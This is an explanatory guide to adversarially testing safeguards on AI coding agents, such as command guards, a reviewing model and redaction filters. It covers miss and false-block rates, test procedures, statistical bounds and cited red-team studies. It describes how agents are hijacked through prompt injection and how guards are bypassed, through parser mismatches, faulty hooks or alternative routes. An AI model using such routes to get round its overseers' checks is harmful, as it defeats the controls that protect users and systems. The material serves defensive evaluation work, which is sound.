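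## How the controls are tested against an adversary

A developer who has just installed a command guard might ask the agent to discard some edits and watch the guard block the command. This demonstration confirms that the guard is running and can stop one command the developer expected it to stop.

A regression suite, such as Yang's benchmark for AgentTrust, is a fixed list of cases with the correct verdict for each. A team can run it after every change to check whether the change broke anything. But developers tend to adjust a guard until it passes, and a perfect score is then weak evidence that the guard handles commands that aren't on the list.

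In an adversarial test, a person or program tries to cause a particular harm despite the control, observes the result and changes the next attempt. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent to read can do the same, so this kind of test comes closest to measuring protection against attackers.

### Four measures

miss rate = harmful cases let through / all harmful cases

false-block rate = legitimate cases stopped / all legitimate cases

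completion rate = legitimate tasks completed / all legitimate tasks attempted

delay = time with the control − time without it

For a redaction filter, the harmful test cases are secrets and the legitimate ones are harmless strings. Testers should report the median delay and a slow case, such as the 99th percentile, because a usually fast control can occasionally delay the agent for seconds.

A miss rate is not very useful without a false-block rate, because a guard that blocks every command never misses a dangerous one. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code shows the trade-off. Its fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reviews whatever the first one flagged. On its own, the fast check blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The fast check alone has the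 lower miss rate, but it would interrupt a session of 500 harmless calls more than 40 times, compared with about twice for the full system.

The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions in real sessions. If it represents 9 of the 52, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Testers should count completed tasks as well as measure the false-block rate, because users care whether the work gets done. When Claude Code's reviewer refuses a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way, so the mistake causes one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to step in. Testers should also compare the number of completed tasks with a run without the control, because agents fail some tasks anyway. The written guardrails in Dai and Wang's trial would have looked much better if the trial had counted only abnormal actions and ignored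 the safe work that the agent abandoned.

### A test procedure

Testers need a container or virtual machine that has no route to production and that they can reset before each case. If a case needs an outside service, a local stand-in can record what it receives. Every credential or other secret in the environment should be fake and unique, so that a search for it can't match anything else.

Before the test, the team writes a policy listing the prohibited effects. For a coding agent, the rules might be that nothing outside the project folder may change and no value from the credentials file may leave the container. Without this policy, testers and developers can argue afterwards about whether a result counts as a failure.

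Some of the legitimate cases should closely resemble the harmful ones. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hand over passwords to fraudulent websites. It paired each fraudulent request with a genuine one that was identical except that it led to the service's real address, so an agent could not do well on both by refusing every password request. All seven models leaked less when asked to sort an inbox than when asked to log in, but they also completed fewer genuine requests. For a command guard, a matching pair might be the same deletion in a test database and in production.

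Testers should judge each case by what happened, not by whether the guard allowed or denied the command. A faulty hook may let a command run even though the guard denied it, or the agent may get the same result another way. Ahmed and colleagues count a leak only when the agent submits one of the fake values to an unauthorised address, regardless of what it reports.

Testers should also run each harmful case without the control and drop any that does no harm, because blocking a command that never worked doesn't show that the control prevents harm. To confirm that the control is switched on, they should try one command it must block and one it must allow.

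The team should rerun every test case, including those the guard previously passed, after any update to the guard, its rules, the agent or the model. Anthropic describes a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automatic reviewer and shared a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Rerunning only the earlier failures would not have revealed these new misses. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

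### Testers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for the majority had reported almost no successful attacks. Most of these defences were designed to make the model resist hostile text or to detect such text. A command guard acts outside the model, so persuasive text has less effect on it. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence in this type of defence is premature, because researchers also test it against fixed sets of attacks.

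NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much adapting attacks to an agent can raise their success rate. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST staff attacked an agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The testers then developed new attacks on some of the agent's tasks and tried them on other tasks, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. The model dates from October 2024, so neither figure applies to current agents. The method is still sound, because testing an attack on new tasks shows whether it works beyond the tasks used to develop it.

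NIST also tested attacks with five harmful goals, trying each 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. An attacker who can send an agent many emails gets many attempts, so testers should report how many they had. The goals ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average gives these goals equal weight regardless of severity, so NIST recommends looking at each one separately.

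A report should also state what the testers knew. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated tester receives only the result of each attempt, success or failure, which is roughly what an outside attacker would know. Giving testers the code makes more sense for an open-source guard, since an attacker can read it too.

OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes FinBot, a capture-the-flag exercise in which people can practise this kind of testing by attacking a system built for the purpose. FinBot simulates a company that uses several agents to register new suppliers, check for fraud, process invoices and send messages. The challenges include prompt injection, tool misuse, data theft and bypassing policies, and OWASP links them to its agentic Top 10. Participants can see how false information from one supplier reaches the agents that administrators use, or how a tampered tool description influences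 an agent that trusts it.

FinBot is useful for training testers and showing developers how an attack spreads. Participants attack OWASP's simulated company, so the exercise doesn't measure how well a team's own guard works. To measure that, the team has to test its own agent with its own rules and tools.

### The guard alone and the guard with an agent

A team can test a guard alone by giving it commands and comparing its verdicts with what the commands do. This is fast enough to run thousands of cases in a regression suite, but it leaves out the agent's behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request before the guard receives anything, or try a different command after the guard blocks the first. The agent may also have tools that bypass the guard. Only a test with a live agent covers these possibilities, but it is slower and its results vary from run to run.

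*ParseGap* (Li, preprint, November 2026) uses both approaches. To test a guard alone, Li's system records the guard's verdict on a command and separately runs the command without the guard, in a container with no network connection. Monitors record which programs start and which files change. The guard fails if it allowed a command whose recorded effects break the policy. Commands that do nothing prohibited don't count as attacks, so they don't distort the guard's results.

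Li found that the guards in shipped coding agents allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy. The preprint omits the details an attacker would need, because Li reported the defects to the developers under a 90-day disclosure period.

### Running exactly what the guard checked

A guard normally interprets a command's text and, if it approves the command, passes the same text to a shell, which interprets it again. The approval is reliable only if the two interpretations match. Li's defence, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation.

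ShellPlan first translates the command into a structured plan that lists each program, its arguments and any files that will receive output. It parses only part of the shell's language and refers everything else to a person. It then compares the plan with a list of permitted forms. For about 20 common programs, the list specifies the allowed options and, where it matters, how many file names may follow. Any unlisted option for these programs is therefore referred to a person. Finally, ShellPlan starts the programs directly from the approved plan, without a shell. It checks the arguments again after filling in variables and file names, since these can change what a program does.

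This is an allowlist that extends down to individual options, so someone has to write the permitted forms for each program.

In the test of the guard alone, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 harmful commands. It referred 12 of 161 legitimate commands, or about 7.5%, to a person.

Li also ran ten models as live agents, each on nine attack tasks and ten legitimate ones. No one was available to approve commands, so any command that ShellPlan referred to a person did not run. The delay in the table is the median for tasks that used the shell.

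| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | None |
| A language model that reviews commands | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.3 milliseconds |

ShellPlan stopped every attack, but the agents completed 19 fewer legitimate tasks than they did unguarded. The reviewing model let six attacks through and reduced the number of completed tasks by only six, though it was thousands of times slower. Losing 19 tasks may be acceptable if a successful attack could destroy a production database, but probably not if the agent works on a disposable copy.

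The six most capable models completed 56 of 60 legitimate tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without it. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with it and 33 without it. The stronger models were better at finding another way to do a task after a refusal. In the 54 legitimate runs where ShellPlan refused at least one command, the agents still completed 36 tasks, so counting only refused commands would overestimate how much ShellPlan reduced task completion.

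The choice of tasks also affected how many completions were lost. Four of the ten legitimate tasks were designed to require shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and those accounted for 15 of the 19 lost completions. On the six standard tasks, the agents completed 49 of 60 with ShellPlan and 53 without it.

But ShellPlan blocks some ordinary work much more often. Li replayed records of real coding agents and looked at the commands that only read files. ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 in one collection and none of 108 in another, because every command in the second began by switching to the project folder, a step ShellPlan can't handle. Its false-block rate was therefore about 7.5%, 25% or 100%, depending on where the commands came from. A team should draw its legitimate test cases from its own agents' records, since how an agent writes commands can affect the false-block rate as much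 as the guard's rules do.

A project's own tests can still cause prohibited effects that the controls don't block. When Li's policy allowed the tests to run, 44 of 398 approved steps had prohibited effects, all caused by the tests.

Li designed the defence, the attacks and the scoring, so someone else needs to confirm the results. Outsiders can't repeat the work until Li releases the software and data, after the disclosure period. But Li set the plan for the replayed records before running them, which limits the scope for choosing favourable results afterwards. Li also reports that line-by-line reviews found eight security faults in an early version of ShellPlan, six in the next and one remaining gap in the version tested here. Reviewers who know how a guard works can evidently find faults in it, so they should keep looking even after it stops every prepared attack.

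### What zero failures proves

Suppose a guard misses a share p of attacks. If n attempts are independent, the chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 90 independent attempts and no failures, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/90, or 3.3%. If the true miss rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. Li gives 4.1% because the preprint uses a two-sided interval, which sets a slightly stricter standard. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 299 clean attempts to rule out a miss rate of 1% at the same level of confidence.

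Li's 90 attempts weren't fully independent, since they consisted of nine attack tasks, each given to ten models. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only nine independent results, and the exact formula would give a bound of about 28%. The right figure is probably between that and the bound for 90 independent attempts, because the models chose different commands for the same task.

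ShellPlan blocked attacks in 71 of the 90 runs. In the other 19, the agent presumably never proposed the harmful command, so the guard wasn't tested. All 90 runs count when judging the agent and guard together, but the bound for ShellPlan alone is about 3/71, or 4.2%, even if the attempts were independent.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that when AI developers report zero successful attacks, they often count repeated attempts or tasks with several attempts each, which can't simply be treated as independent trials. For example, Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts, consisting of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, succeeded against its current models with the automatic reviewer. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if each scenario counts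 once. NIST's results suggest that repeats can be far from independent. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, but this happened only 80% of the time.

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. The outside company that ran Anthropic's 720 attempts had developed the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how the system would do against attacks designed for it. Besides a large enough sample, Kaur requires that the test inputs represent those in actual use and that good performance extend beyond the particular examples. An attacker undermines both conditions by choosing the input least like the ones the guard handles well. If a guard misses 1% of the commands in a test, an attacker who finds one of the missed commands can use it every time.

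A single failure can therefore be more informative than a long run of successes. If testers can reproduce it, they know the harm is possible, which no number of successes can rule out.

### A small test for a redaction filter

A team could test a redaction filter with fake versions of ten kinds of secret that its agents commonly handle, such as database passwords, cloud keys and private keys. These fakes are a kind of canary credential, and they have to be realistic enough for the filter to recognise them as secrets. If the filter verifies a token's checksum, for example, the fake token needs a valid one. Otherwise the filter may be right to ignore the token, and the testers will record a miss in error.

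The testers place each kind of secret in six locations: a file, the output of a successful command, the error from a failed command, a user's message, the arguments of a tool call and the agent's answer. This gives 60 cases. For the legitimate cases, they collect 200 harmless strings from the agent's past work, including commit hashes, identifiers and public keys. They also choose 20 ordinary tasks for the agent to complete with and without the filter.

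A local program stands in for the model's provider and records everything the agent would have sent. The testers run the 60 cases without the filter to confirm that each secret reaches the places they are monitoring. Then they switch the filter on, repeat the cases and search the recorded requests, the transcript and the monitoring data for each secret. They should also search for common encodings and long fragments of each secret, because a filter may remove only part of a key. The testers can connect a real model for the full tasks because all the secrets are fake.

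Suppose the filter misses 3 of the 60 secrets, a miss rate of 5%, and removes 4 of the 200 harmless strings, a false-block rate of 2%. If the agent completes 18 of the 20 tasks with the filter and 19 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance. The testers should also break down the misses by location. If all three came from failed commands, the cause is probably a missing hook, which better patterns won't fix.

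If the filter misses nothing, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, assuming the cases are independent. But a filter that recognises a kind of secret in one location will often recognise it in the others. If the result depends only on the kind of secret, there are ten independent results and the bound is about 26%. Adding more kinds of secret would then improve the test more than adding copies of the same kinds.

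After the first round, a tester who knows the filter's rules tries to get secrets past it by changing how the secrets are written or what text surrounds them. The developers use some of the successful attempts to improve the filter, and the tester holds back the rest for the next round. The team then reruns all the tests, including those on harmless strings, because a broader pattern may redact more of them.

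After each task, the testers should also check that the agent hasn't replaced a key in the project's files with a redaction marker, because a count of leaks won't include that damage.
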